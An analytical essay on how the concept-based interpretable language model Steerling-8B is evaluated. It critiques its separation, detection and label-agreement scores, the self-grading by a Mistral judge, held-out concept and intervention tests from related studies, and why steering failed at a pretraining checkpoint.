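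The theorem does not rule out separating Steerling-8B's known concepts, because they have labels. But the independence loss cannot give the unknown concepts clear meanings, because it depends only on their sum. Every way of dividing that sum among the unknown concepts gives the same loss, whether each concept has one clear meaning or a mixture of dozens.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it. For each number, the encoder gives a mean and a spread, and training draws a random value from that range. With most methods, the penalty acted on these random values and made them nearly uncorrelated. But people who use the representation afterwards normally take the means, which stayed correlated under all but one of the six methods.

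Random noise can hide a correlation. If two means each have a variance of 0.01 and their correlation is 0.9, their covariance is 0.009. Drawing random values might add 0.99 to each variance, bringing it to 1. The correlation between the drawn values is then only 0.009.

Something similar could happen in Steerling-8B. For much of pretraining, the penalty acted on an unknown part that teacher forcing had often replaced with its ideal target, whereas the finished model uses its own predictions. A separation score is informative only if it is measured on the representation that people will inspect and edit, including the residual.

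### Features that look separate but do not act separately

Even a representation with one concept per variable may not give selective control. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders on two small language models. They generated about 383,000 sentences from a grammar, which gave them perfect labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). It also let them set how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data.

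The features looked well separated by the usual measures, which rely on correlation and prediction. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier typically needed at least 10 of them before adding more made little difference.

The researchers then steered. For each concept value, such as "science", they chose the feature with the greatest estimated influence on it, set that feature to five times its highest normal activation, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. They summarised the result as

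selectivity = effect on the intended concept / total effect on unrelated concepts

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one of the 12 conditions. At 0.3, the unrelated effects add up to more than three times the intended one. That total is spread over about eight other concept values, so a typical side effect was roughly 40 percent the size of the intended effect. A few features were much more selective, with the best reaching 2.74. The side effects were about as widespread when concepts were almost uncorrelated, so correlations in the training data were not the main cause.

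Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every test. The features therefore didn't interfere with each other, but each one still changed concepts it wasn't supposed to represent. This bears on Guide Labs' case for linear separation, because additive contributions make the effect of an edit predictable but don't prevent the edit from changing the wrong concepts.

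The steering pushed features far outside their normal range, which may have caused part of the side effects. The sentences were also artificial, with only four concepts. Sparse autoencoders are trained on a finished model, while Steerling-8B learned its concepts from labels. Classifiers trained on labels identified the concepts better than the autoencoders in this study, but they also got worse once the correlation between two concepts exceeded about 0.5. In a library of 33,732 concepts, many pairs are likely to be that strongly correlated within particular kinds of text.

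### A score and a training method from the same paper

Labels can also improve a sparse autoencoder. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich et al., 2025) proposes both a score for how well a single feature captures a single concept and a training method that raises that score. The method, a guided sparse autoencoder, reserves one feature for each labelled concept and adds a loss that trains this feature to match the label, alongside the usual loss for reconstructing hidden states.

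The score combines three quantities. Capacity is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept. Local disentanglement is twice the drop in accuracy after removing that feature and using the next best one. Global disentanglement is 1 minus the average gain from adding more features to the best one. Then

score = capacity × (local + global) / 2

A feature gets a perfect score of 1 when it detects the concept every time, no other feature does better than chance, and adding other features doesn't improve detection. The researchers tested the method on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using labels for toxic language, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information.

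| Average over the three datasets | Ordinary autoencoder | Guided autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Local disentanglement | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Global disentanglement | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.27 | 0.52 |

The score nearly doubled, and the guided feature is clearly a better detector, since an ordinary autoencoder needed 41 features on average to match it. The figures also imply that the next best feature had an accuracy of 0.70 − 0.02/2 = 0.69 in the ordinary autoencoder and 0.86 − 0.29/2, or about 0.72, in the guided one. The concept was therefore at least as easy to detect in the remaining features as before. Local disentanglement rose because the reserved feature improved, not because the concept disappeared from the others. This is expected, because the training objective rewards the reserved feature for matching the label and does nothing to remove the concept from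 other features.

The scale is also misleading at the low end. If no feature carries any information about a concept, the best one has an accuracy of 0.5, local disentanglement is 0 and global disentanglement is 1. The formula then gives 0.25, almost the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.27, even though that autoencoder detects the concepts to some extent.

Besides computing their own score, Härle and colleagues steered the language model and rated the results with a concept classifier and a language model that judged text quality. On this combined measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the guided autoencoder beat the ordinary one in all four tests, by 0.02 to 0.08. For toxicity, the guided autoencoder scored 0.98, the ordinary one 0.95, and the unsteered model 0.89. These gains are evidence that guidance helps, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the doubled score.

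The steering test counts a success when the intended concept changes and the text stays fluent, so it does not measure whether other concepts change too. The researchers report slight activity in the features of closely related concepts. With labels for 24 kinds of private information, they could have checked whether suppressing names also suppressed addresses.

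## Label agreement and self-graded evaluation

Label agreement is the only one of Steerling-8B's four scores that a language model assigns. The model rates from 1 to 5 how well the words a concept promotes match the concept's name. The same model also helped create the names, so how much the ratings can show depends partly on where the names came from.

### From a vector to a mark

Anyone can find the words that a concept promotes most, because the model's weights are public. The method is to take the dot product of the concept's vector with the output layer's weights for each of the 100,281 tokens in the vocabulary, then sort the results. In Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), an outside user did this with a few lines of code and used it to search for concepts when Guide Labs had no official way to look them up by name.

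Guide Labs uses "academic publishers" as an example concept in its instructions to the judging model. The instructions count the first five tokens below as relevant to it. The dot products are invented.

| Token | Dot product with the concept's vector |
|---|---|
| "ISBN" | 2.4 |
| "Wiley" | 2.3 |
| "paperback" | 2.0 |
| "imprint" | 1.8 |
| "Penguin" | 1.5 |
| "the" | 0.1 |
| "breakpoints" | −1.6 |

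The judge is Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. It reads a one-sentence description of the concept along with the tokens. If it sees the top five tokens, the concept should get a 5, the mark for tokens that clearly represent the concept. If "the" and "her" replaced "imprint" and "Penguin", the concept should get a 3, the mark for a list with some relevant tokens and many off-topic ones. A 1 means the tokens don't represent the concept at all. The final score is the average mark over a random sample of concepts.

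Computing the score doesn't require running the model on any text, so the score gives no information about when a concept is active.

The score also leaves out the words at the bottom of the list. When Madsen and colleagues tried to suppress a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its vector, the publishing words became less likely, but unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. These words had negative dot products with the vector, so subtracting it raised their logits. Guide Labs solved this by subtracting only the positive part of each concept's effect. A judge who saw both ends of the list might have given the concept a lower score.

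Very different libraries could also have an average of 3.77. For example, 77 percent of concepts could have got a 4 and the rest a 3, or 69 percent could have got a 5 and 31 percent a 1. In the second case, over 10,000 concepts would have names unrelated to the words they promote.

### Where the labels came from

Guide Labs made its concepts with a pipeline called Atlas, which split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks. A language model then gave each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for its topic, purpose, tone and other features. A passage about a video game might get "video-games", "how-to" and "informative". This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

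The tagging model was also Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Guide Labs had tried models from two other families, but one tended to get stuck in repetitive loops and the other often returned the wrong number of fields. Even a 1 percent rate of badly formatted answers would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. Reliable formatting was a large part of why Guide Labs chose Mistral, the smallest model that kept to the format.

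Next, Guide Labs turned each tag into a vector that represents its meaning and grouped nearby vectors into 80,000 clusters. "Missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" should end up in the same cluster. Mistral gave each cluster three scores from 1 to 10 for how well its tags belonged together. Guide Labs kept only clusters that scored at least 9 for tags near the centre, 7 for tags at the edge and 8 for a random selection, which removed about 17,000. For each remaining cluster, Mistral read 50 to 100 tags and wrote a label of up to six words and a one-sentence description.

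Many clusters still had nearly the same meaning as others, so Guide Labs linked concepts with very similar labels and descriptions and had a language model write one new label for each linked group. After two or three rounds, about 33,600 concepts remained. The other 126 known concepts come from fixed lists that Guide Labs drew up for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment.

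Running a 24-billion-parameter model over the whole training corpus would have been expensive, so Guide Labs trained a much smaller annotator to predict the concepts in a chunk. The annotator learned from 2.3 million of the chunks that Mistral had tagged, then labelled about 11 billion chunks.

| Step | Model that did it |
|---|---|
| Tagging the sample of text | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |
| Turning tags into vectors for clustering | all-mpnet-base-v2, a small model for comparing sentences |
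| Deciding which clusters were coherent | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |
| Naming and describing the clusters | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |
| Finding duplicates | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Labelling the whole corpus | An annotator built on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Rating whether tags and concepts fit the text | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |
| Rating label agreement | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B |

The same model graded steering too. For Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 2,000 pieces of generated text.

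In the prompt for label agreement, Guide Labs tells the judge that it will see "the concept's human-assigned label and description". But language models wrote nearly all the labels in the library, and people only rated a sample of them afterward. The wording might make the judge more likely to accept a label and look for ways the words fit it. The effect could well be tiny, and Guide Labs could measure it by deleting "human-assigned" and running the judge again.

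### How accurate the labels are

Mistral also rated how well the tags and concepts fit the text, again from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the concepts derived from them averaged 3.50. The annotator's predictions on new chunks averaged only 2.94, just below the score for "moderately present". These predictions matter most because the same annotator labeled both Steerling-8B's training text and the validation text.

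Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, though the rubric defines a 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related", with perhaps only a surface-level mention. By that standard the results look excellent, with 97.5 percent of the original tags passing, for example. A low threshold makes sense for the tags, since Guide Labs wanted to miss as little as possible at that stage and could remove poor tags later. It makes less sense for the final labels, which Steerling-8B learns to reproduce.

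The labels are also incomplete, so a missing tag doesn't show that the concept was absent. Guide Labs therefore treated untagged concepts as unknown when it trained the annotator. It also declined to judge the annotator by ordinary precision, which would count a correct prediction as a mistake whenever Mistral had failed to tag the concept.

Steerling-8B's detection loss treats every concept that the annotator left out as absent. Suppose a paragraph explains how ballots transfer when a candidate is eliminated, but the annotator, which can list only a limited number of concepts, omits "ranked-choice voting". If Steerling-8B gives that concept a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If it gives 0.1, its loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Training and the detection score on validation text therefore both reward the model for missing the concept too.

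### Degrees of self-grading

An evaluation is self-graded to the extent that it shares parts with the process it evaluates. The two can share the objective, the labels, the judge or the authors, and each shared part can hide different mistakes.

An evaluation that uses the training objective can't reveal that the objective was a poor proxy. For instance, the separation score falls when the unknown part shrinks, whether or not the concepts are better separated. Such an evaluation will still reveal that a model memorised its training text if it is run on new data.

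Using the same annotator's labels for training and evaluation hides systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose the annotator marks "ranked-choice voting" on every chunk that mentions a runoff, and 40 percent of those chunks are about ordinary two-round elections. A model that learns the annotator's rule gets a perfect score on validation text, although 40 percent of its detections are wrong. A model that learns the real concept misses 40 percent of the labelled chunks and scores worse. If the annotator's mistakes were random, no model could predict them from the text, so they would lower every model's score.

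Labels from an independent source would expose the systematic errors. Guide Labs announced in *Atlas* that it would release a 10-billion-token collection of web text annotated with its own concept library. Outsiders could have people or other models label part of that text and see where those labels differ from the pipeline's.

A judge that also helped make the labels may repeat its own mistakes when it grades. For example, Mistral might tag text about two-round elections as "ranked-choice voting". The annotator would learn the same error, and the concept's vector would come to promote "runoff" and "second round". Mistral would then give these words a 5 for matching the name "ranked-choice voting", where an expert on elections might give a 3. A judge from another company might detect the error, though models trained on similar text could share it.

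This has limits, because Mistral had no direct influence on the vectors. They come from training Steerling-8B on more than a trillion tokens of human and synthetic text labelled by the annotator. If the vector for "academic publishers" promoted the names of fish, it should still get a low score from Mistral. Sharing a judge also matters less for comparisons. When two versions of a model score 3.7 and 2.6 on the same library, the judge's errors could explain the gap only if they raised one version's score much more than the other's.

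A model's developers can also influence its evaluation without changing the objective, the labels or the judge, because they choose the rubric, the pass mark, the sample and which results to publish. Someone outside Guide Labs might have required a score of 3 for success instead of 2. Public weights reduce this problem because others can recalculate the scores using their own choices. Madsen and colleagues also published results that reflect badly on their model, including its failure to respond to steering, which a company trying to make itself look good would probably have left out.

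| Score | Same objective as training | Same labels | Judge that helped make the labels | Same authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes | Yes | No judge | Yes |
| Separation | Yes | No | No judge | Yes |
| Contribution | Indirectly | No | No judge | Yes |
| Label agreement | Partly, after pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Label agreement is the score least closely linked to the training objective, so Madsen and colleagues present it as a test of something beyond that objective. But it is also the only score for which the judge helped produce the reference labels.

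### Did training target label agreement?

Madsen and colleagues say that no training objective directly supervises label agreement. In pretraining, the detection loss adjusts a concept's activation but not its vector, and the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the unknown part. So only the language-modelling loss shapes the known concepts' vectors, and it rewards correct predictions of hidden tokens without reference to concept names.

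It can still produce label agreement quite predictably. When the loss reaches a concept's vector, one training step changes the vector in proportion to

k × (W_actual − Σ pᵥ Wᵥ)

Here k is the concept's activation, W_actual is the output layer's list of weights for the token that appeared, and the sum is the average of these lists over all tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities pᵥ. The step increases how much the vector promotes the actual token and decreases how much it promotes the tokens to which the model gave high probability.

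With teacher forcing, k is 1 throughout every chunk that has the label and 0 everywhere else. Suppose "ISBN" often appears in chunks labelled "academic publishers", and the model gives it too low a probability there. Each appearance pushes the vector towards "ISBN". Common words such as "the" have little lasting effect, because the model already predicts them about as often as they occur. Over many steps, the vector collects words that are unusually frequent in the labelled chunks, which are the words that a judge would recognise as fitting the name. (The residual can cancel some of this effect by making up for whatever the known concepts add or leave out. Dropping it at random during training helps to prevent that.)

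This would also explain why label agreement was so much worse in the trial that phased out teacher forcing early. In that trial, the activations came from a still unreliable concept layer, so the vectors picked up words from the wrong passages. Madsen and colleagues themselves attribute label agreement to the combination of the concept labels and the language-modelling loss. "Not directly supervised" is therefore accurate for pretraining, but the result is less surprising than the phrase suggests. The score shows that the vectors have picked up the vocabulary of the labelled text.

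The claim is also weaker for the design than for the loss, because the developers kept teacher forcing at 50 percent partly to protect this score. And in the steering phases of mid-training, an added loss targeted something very close to it:

loss = −ln(total probability of the concept's characteristic words)

The loss is 2.30 if those words have a combined probability of 10 percent, and 0.69 if it is 50 percent. Madsen and colleagues introduced this loss because a concept's vector might otherwise give weight to unrelated tokens, such as filler words.

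Label agreement nevertheless rose only from 3.73 to 3.77 during mid-training. These figures don't isolate the effect of the steering loss, because mid-training also phased out teacher forcing. If the phase-out lowered the score by 0.3, as the earlier trial suggests it might have, the steering loss could have raised it by 0.34. If the phase-out didn't lower the score, because the vectors had already formed, the steering loss added at most a few hundredths of a point. The four steering phases used about 1.6 billion tokens, or 1 percent of mid-training, and came near the start, so later training could have undone some of their effect.

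The rise also doesn't show that the loss worked, because instruction tuning raised the score by another 0.04, to 3.81, without any steering loss. A change this small may be sampling noise. If marks have a standard deviation of 1 and the judge rates a fresh random sample of n concepts each time, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n), which is 0.10 for 200 concepts. Each sample would need about 5,000 concepts for a difference of 0.04 to be twice the standard error, or fewer if the judge rated the same concepts both times.

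Madsen and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models for 10 billion tokens each, one with the steering phases and one without, and compared them on language benchmarks and steering. Rating both models for label agreement would show much more clearly how the steering loss affected the score.

Until then, the best figure for the claim that label agreement emerges without direct training is 3.73, from the end of pretraining. This problem doesn't affect the trend across smaller models, because they had no steering phases. Both results still depend on Mistral's grading.

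### How reliable are a language model's marks?

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models grading summaries rated their own above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing showed a stronger bias.

It is unclear how far self-preference affects label agreement. Mistral wrote many of the names but not the word lists, and it judges how well the two fit, not how good the names are. The bias is a more obvious concern where Mistral rated its own tags, which averaged 3.62, compared with 2.94 for the annotator's predictions. Part of the gap could be self-preference, but Madsen and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the annotator's incomplete training labels and the caps on its output. The low rating also shows that Mistral doesn't simply approve whatever the pipeline produces.

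People rated the tags and the tag-based concepts on a sample of 50 chunks. Their ratings followed Mistral's but were about 0.4 points higher, so Madsen and colleagues regard Mistral's as conservative. This is good evidence that Mistral isn't generally lenient on that task, but weaker evidence that it isn't lenient on label agreement, where the judge is given a list of isolated tokens instead of a passage. A model that is strict about whether a concept appears in a text might be lenient about whether "imprint" relates to publishing, especially when its instructions tell it to count loosely related words.

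Another Guide Labs evaluation raises the question of whether such marks can distinguish good concepts from mediocre ones. In its post on the unknown concepts, the company compared them with the known concepts in two ways. The known concepts did clearly better on a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, where most scored about 0.35 to 0.45, against 0.20 to 0.30 for the unknown ones. But when a language model rated how crisp each concept was from 0 to 10, based on its top words and label, both groups clustered around 7 or 8.

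Guide Labs suggests that the unknown concepts may be as crisp as the known ones, and that their lower coherence may reflect the lack of labels in training. The marks may also be too coarse to show a real difference. The comparison favours the unknown concepts in one respect, because someone names them only after looking at the words they promote, so the names naturally fit those words. The test is harder for known concepts, since Atlas fixed their names before Steerling-8B existed.

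That difference also matters for a well-known result about automated explanations. To score a feature of a sparse autoencoder, researchers often have a language model describe the feature from passages that activate it, then check whether the description predicts which other passages will. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The explanation scores were similar to those for trained transformers. This can happen because even a random network's hidden state depends on the words it receives. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, but the description doesn't show that the network has learned to use the word for anything.

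A random vector would probably do badly on label agreement for known concepts, because it would promote arbitrary tokens and the judge would have to match them with a name chosen in advance, such as "academic publishers". The result is more troubling for unknown concepts, where someone can choose a name to fit whatever tokens the vector promotes.

Madsen and colleagues cite a similar finding against sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues found that randomised versions matched fully trained ones at detecting labelled concepts from a few features and at editing a model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values also learned different features. Madsen and colleagues take this as a reason to build concepts into the model, but it is equally a reason to compare the built-in concepts' scores with those of a simple substitute.

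For label agreement, random vectors would be too easy to beat. A more demanding substitute would use nothing but word counts. For each concept, someone could find the words that are unusually frequent in the labelled chunks and add up the output layer's weights for those words:

substitute vector = sum of Wᵥ over the concept's characteristic words

This vector would promote the characteristic words and others with similar weights, so the judge could rate it highly even though Steerling-8B had never used it to predict anything. If the substitutes averaged 3.8, a score of 3.77 would show only that training had recovered the word counts. If they averaged 2.5, the trained vectors would have captured something about the concepts that word counts miss.

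Researchers could also replace the marks with a matching test, for which the score expected from guessing is known. Guide Labs has a version on its website in which visitors match five concepts, such as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography", with five lists of words. Someone who guesses gets one pair right on average and all five right once in 120 attempts. This version is easy partly because the concepts have little in common. If the choices included "ranked-choice voting", "two-round elections" and "proportional representation", a player or a judging model would need lists that distinguish each concept from similar ones. A vector that promoted "ballot", "candidate" and "vote" might get a 5 from Mistral under any of these three names but would do little to distinguish them.

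## Held-out tests: data, concepts and interventions

Holding something out of training, like replacing the labels or the judge, makes an evaluation less dependent on the process it evaluates. Developers routinely hold out text, but they can also hold out a concept, a combination of features or a kind of intervention. Each of these rules out a different explanation for a good score.

| What the test holds out | Explanation of a good score that it rules out | Example for "ranked-choice voting" |
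|---|---|---|
| Text, with the same labeller | The model memorised its training text | Use new articles with labels from the same annotator |
| The source of the labels | The model learned the labeller's mistakes | Have election experts label the articles |
| The concept | The model represents only what its labels pointed out | Delete this concept from the training labels, then look for a variable that tracks it |
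| A familiar combination of features | The model infers the concept from what usually accompanies it | Use a passage about a film academy that ranks its nominees |
| The intervention | The variable tracks the concept but gives no control over the output | Add the concept's vector and see whether the text turns to ranked-choice voting |

The rows are ordered roughly from the tests closest to training to those furthest from it. None of Steerling-8B's four scores comes from a test that holds out anything beyond text, such as concepts or interventions.

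### Concepts that the labels left out

To hold out a concept properly, researchers need to know which concepts matter for the answer, and with real data they rarely do. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures of fictional robots that belong to one of two types. They wrote the rule that determines the type from the robot's body parts, so they knew what a model needed to detect. One relevant feature is whether the feet are pointed or flat. There are five foot shapes of each kind, but the training pictures contained only six of the ten.

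Some of the models had a single concept for pointed feet. Others had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes in the training pictures, which is what an annotator looking at the pictures would have listed. The researchers then tested both kinds of model on all ten foot shapes and replaced the uncertain concept values with the true ones.

| Concept list | Accuracy on familiar feet | Accuracy on new feet |
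|---|---|---|
| One concept for pointed feet | 93% | 91% |
| Six concepts for familiar shapes | 92% | 77% |

A test on new pictures of familiar feet would have found almost no difference between the two lists. Correcting the concepts could not close the gap either, because all six foot concepts are truly absent from a robot with a new foot shape, and the list has no other concepts to describe its feet. After correction, the model with the single concept scored 92 percent, compared with 88 for an ordinary network, while the model with six stayed about two points behind the ordinary network.

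Models with room for unlabelled information could in principle have filled the gap, but none of them beat the ordinary network either. One of them, the concept embedding model, did contain the information, since a probe trained on robots with the new feet was 99 percent accurate at telling whether their feet were pointed. A probe trained on familiar feet was only 30 to 90 percent accurate on the new ones, so the model stored the feature in a form that its final step, also trained on familiar feet, could not use reliably.

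Steerling-8B's unknown concepts are supposed to cover concepts missing from its library. One could test this by training a small model with a few hundred concepts deleted from the labels, then checking whether an unknown concept comes to track each deleted concept. The robots are a reason to also check that changing the unknown concept changes the output.

### Familiar features in new combinations

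A model can identify a bird's species and infer its features from the species instead of detecting them in the image. Ordinary test photographs do not reveal this, because every blue jay in them has a blue crown. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) therefore created *SUB*, a set of bird pictures with one feature changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

Image generators tend to respond to such a request with an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues got around this by generating two images at once from the same random noise. One was meant to show the altered blue jay, and the other a bird for which the new feature was easier to draw. They averaged the generator's steps wherever these were similar for both images, and did so less as the images took shape. For each pairing of species and feature, they made 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which another model detected the new feature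 with the highest confidence. After people checked samples and removed unreliable pairings, 38,400 pictures remained, covering 33 species and 768 pairings.

The table gives results for several models trained on the CUB bird photographs. The human figure for ordinary photographs is how often the label for a single photograph matched the majority label for its species.

| Detector | Concept accuracy, ordinary photographs | Finds the new feature | Stops reporting the old one |
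|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained jointly | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| Standard model, trained independently | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Concept embedding model | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |

Bader and colleagues point out that every model found the new feature less often than a coin toss would, but a coin toss is an odd standard because most features are absent from most birds. The sum of the last two columns is more informative. A detector that reports a feature in a fixed share of pictures, whatever they show, scores a total of 100, and one that goes purely by the original species gets zero on both. The standard models' totals are 88 and 92, so they did no better than detectors that ignore the picture. The separate networks' total is almost exactly 100 because they nearly always answered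 "absent", which was still enough for 79 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs. Only the concept embedding model, at 133, clearly responded to the change, and people reached 191.

The models with the best ordinary scores were therefore not the best on altered birds. The evidence on concept embedding models is conflicting. They did well on heat maps but barely reacted when researchers covered the relevant body part, and on SUB they did best in a group that performed poorly overall.

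Part of the drop may have other causes. The pictures are synthetic, and a model trained on photographs might do worse on them even without a changed feature. Bader and colleagues limited this problem by using only species whose generated pictures a separate bird classifier always recognised. SUB's labels also differ from CUB's. People judged 98.9 percent of SUB's labels correct, whereas in CUB, when a species' list included a feature, the label for the individual photograph agreed only 57.5 percent of the time. However, training on labels for individual photographs did not help, as those models found the new feature in at most 33 percent of pictures.

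General models that match images with text had a milder form of the same problem, though they had not trained on CUB's concept labels. When choosing among a feature's possible values, they picked the new value 39 to 47 percent of the time, compared with the 9 percent expected from guessing. They picked the original value 18 to 27 percent of the time, although it was no longer in the picture. Concept labels therefore cannot be the only cause of the shortcut. Alshami and colleagues have since made SUB one of the tests in CBM-Bench.

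*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its tests of concept detection include passages that use a related word in a different sense. A test for the concept of ranked-choice voting, for example, could include a passage about runoff from a heavy storm, because a detector that has only learned the word "runoff" would respond to it.

An altered input can also show how small errors add up. Skirzyński and colleagues rendered their Sudoku boards at a lower resolution, which made each of the 27 concept detectors only a few percentage points less accurate. But if each detector is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, 24 percent of boards contain at least one error, and if each is wrong 3 percent of the time, 56 percent do. The researchers had the models decide only the boards on which they could be 99 percent accurate and pass the rest to a person.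 The standard concept bottleneck model decided 80 percent of the boards at the higher resolution and 59 percent at the lower one. An ordinary network decided only 3 percent at the higher resolution and 4 percent at the lower one, so concepts helped a lot even on the harder images.

### Corrections as a test

Skirzyński and colleagues also used the robots to test interventions. In some versions, they had an image model label the concepts instead of using the true labels, as developers often do to save money. In those versions, replacing the standard model's uncertain concept values with the true ones lowered its accuracy from 72 to 54 percent.

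To find out why, the researchers replaced the values with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding added no new information and changed no answer, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final step had been relying on information in the exact graded values, a problem called leakage, and any correction destroyed that information. True values helped models that had learned from true labels more than their own rounded answers did.

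A test without corrections can favour the model that is less accurate once people correct it. Whether a robot has knees matters for its type, but the detector for knees did no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a version whose final step ignored knees. Without interventions, it was more accurate than the original, which still used the detector's worthless signal. When someone supplied the true values, the original gained about 8 points and the other version only 1 or 2, so the original became the more accurate of the two.

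The source of the corrections matters too. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80 percent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42 percent of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11 percent. The language model's corrections helped less because its mistakes were concentrated on knees, where corrections were most needed.

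### The steering test on Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the developers tried to steer a late pretraining checkpoint of Steerling-8B, whose training had not prepared it for steering. They chose 72 concepts at random and, following a procedure based on AxBench, had the model write 128 tokens from a fixed prompt for each. To steer, they scaled the concept's vector to a standard length, multiplied it by a strength and added it to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer of the main network onwards. They set the strength so that each vector's largest effect on any token's logit was the same.

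The Mistral model that judged label agreement rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 for quality. The summary is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

harmonic mean = 2 / (1/concept + 1/quality)

It is high only if both ratings are. The prompting method simply put the concept's label and description before the prompt.

| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
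|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Late pretraining | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Late pretraining | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, no steering phases | Steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| After 10 billion more tokens, with steering phases | Steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| After full mid-training (150 billion tokens) | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

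Steering the pretraining checkpoint brought the concept through more strongly than prompting did, but the developers identified two failures. The text was much worse than with prompting, although only 12 percent worse than with no intervention. Some concepts also never became active at any strength. The developers put the share at "roughly one third" in a sentence about less frequent concepts, so it could mean a third of all the concepts they tested or a third of the rarer ones.

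A concept can appear in the text even when it stays inactive in the concept layer. The residual and the unknown part carry whatever the known concepts leave out, so a steering vector that the concept layer doesn't detect still reaches the output layer through them. For example, the vector can make "ballot" more likely while the activation of "ranked-choice voting" stays near zero. A judge who reads only the text would count this as successful steering, but the model's own explanation would attribute the change to the residual or an unnamed concept.

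Taking the averages first also inflates the summary score. Suppose one text scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores 0 and 2. Both averages are 1, so the harmonic mean is 1, even though each text's own harmonic mean is 0. When the harmonic mean was calculated for each text and then averaged, Steerling-8B scored 0.843 at the pretraining checkpoint and 0.963 after mid-training.

An earlier evaluation shows why the comparison with prompting matters. In February 2026, Guide Labs tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported a harmonic mean of 0.997, against 0.029 without steering. The company took this as confirmation that steering did not seriously sacrifice quality, but the evaluation had no prompting baseline. The later evaluation used different prompts and gave steering almost the same score, 1.020, which looked like a weakness next to 1.156 for prompting.

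### Two explanations of the failure

One explanation is that the scores did not reflect a real defect. Detection, contribution and label agreement had drifted only modestly when the checkpoint could not be steered reliably. Guide Labs had presented the contribution score as relevant to control, so anyone relying on it would have expected the concepts to respond. These three scores also changed little during mid-training, while steering improved from clearly worse than prompting to about level with the earlier prompting result. Separation had worsened sharply before the failed test, but we can't tell from a single case whether that predicted the failure or was a coincidence.

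The other explanation is that the test was unfair. The scores describe the concept layer when nobody interferes with the model, but steering added vectors several steps earlier, in layers that had never received such an input. Direct edits to the concept layer, by contrast, work without special training. In the earlier example, changing the activation of "ranked-choice voting" from 0.8 to 0 and leaving the rest alone lowers the logit of "ballot" by exactly 2.0. The developers favour this second explanation and attribute both failures to the lack of steering during pretraining.

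Their own comparison only partly supports them. Two models in the table trained for 10 billion more tokens and differed only in whether that training included the steering phases. The concept rating rose from the pretraining checkpoint by 0.136 without those phases and by 0.172 with them, so most of the improvement didn't require the model to practise steering. Quality, however, rose by only 0.017 without the phases, compared with 0.167 with them. Unfamiliarity therefore explains the poor text much better than it explains how weakly the concepts came through.

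It may also explain the inactive concepts. One of the two losses in the steering phases was

response loss = −ln(activation of the added concept)

averaged over the positions where the developers added the vector. It is 4.6 if the activation is 0.01 and almost zero if it is 0.99. Afterwards, the model activated the target concept in a single step at the standard strength. The developers give no matching figure for the model without steering phases, so ordinary mid-training may have fixed some of this too.

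Both explanations could be true. The scores may have been accurate for the model's predictions when nobody intervened, in which case the mistake was expecting them to show how well the model could be controlled. For a user who wants to steer the model, the reason for the failure matters less than the lack of any clear sign of it in the scores.

The final result is also weaker evidence of an advantage over prompting than it seems, because the prompting score of 1.156 comes from the pretraining checkpoint. Mid-training improved the model on every language benchmark, so it probably made the model better at following prompts too. The right comparison for 1.148 is with prompting the same finished model.

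### What "training-supported" interventions exclude

Guide Labs builds the second explanation into its definition of faithfulness. The validity condition allows only interventions from a "training-supported intervention family". When a concept is edited, its value must stay within the range that occurs naturally.

Steerling-8B's mask token prevents some misleading results in tests of how much a word contributes to a prediction. Suppose someone tests the word "transfer" by replacing it with a row of zeros. If the model was never trained on such an input, its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the word is important.

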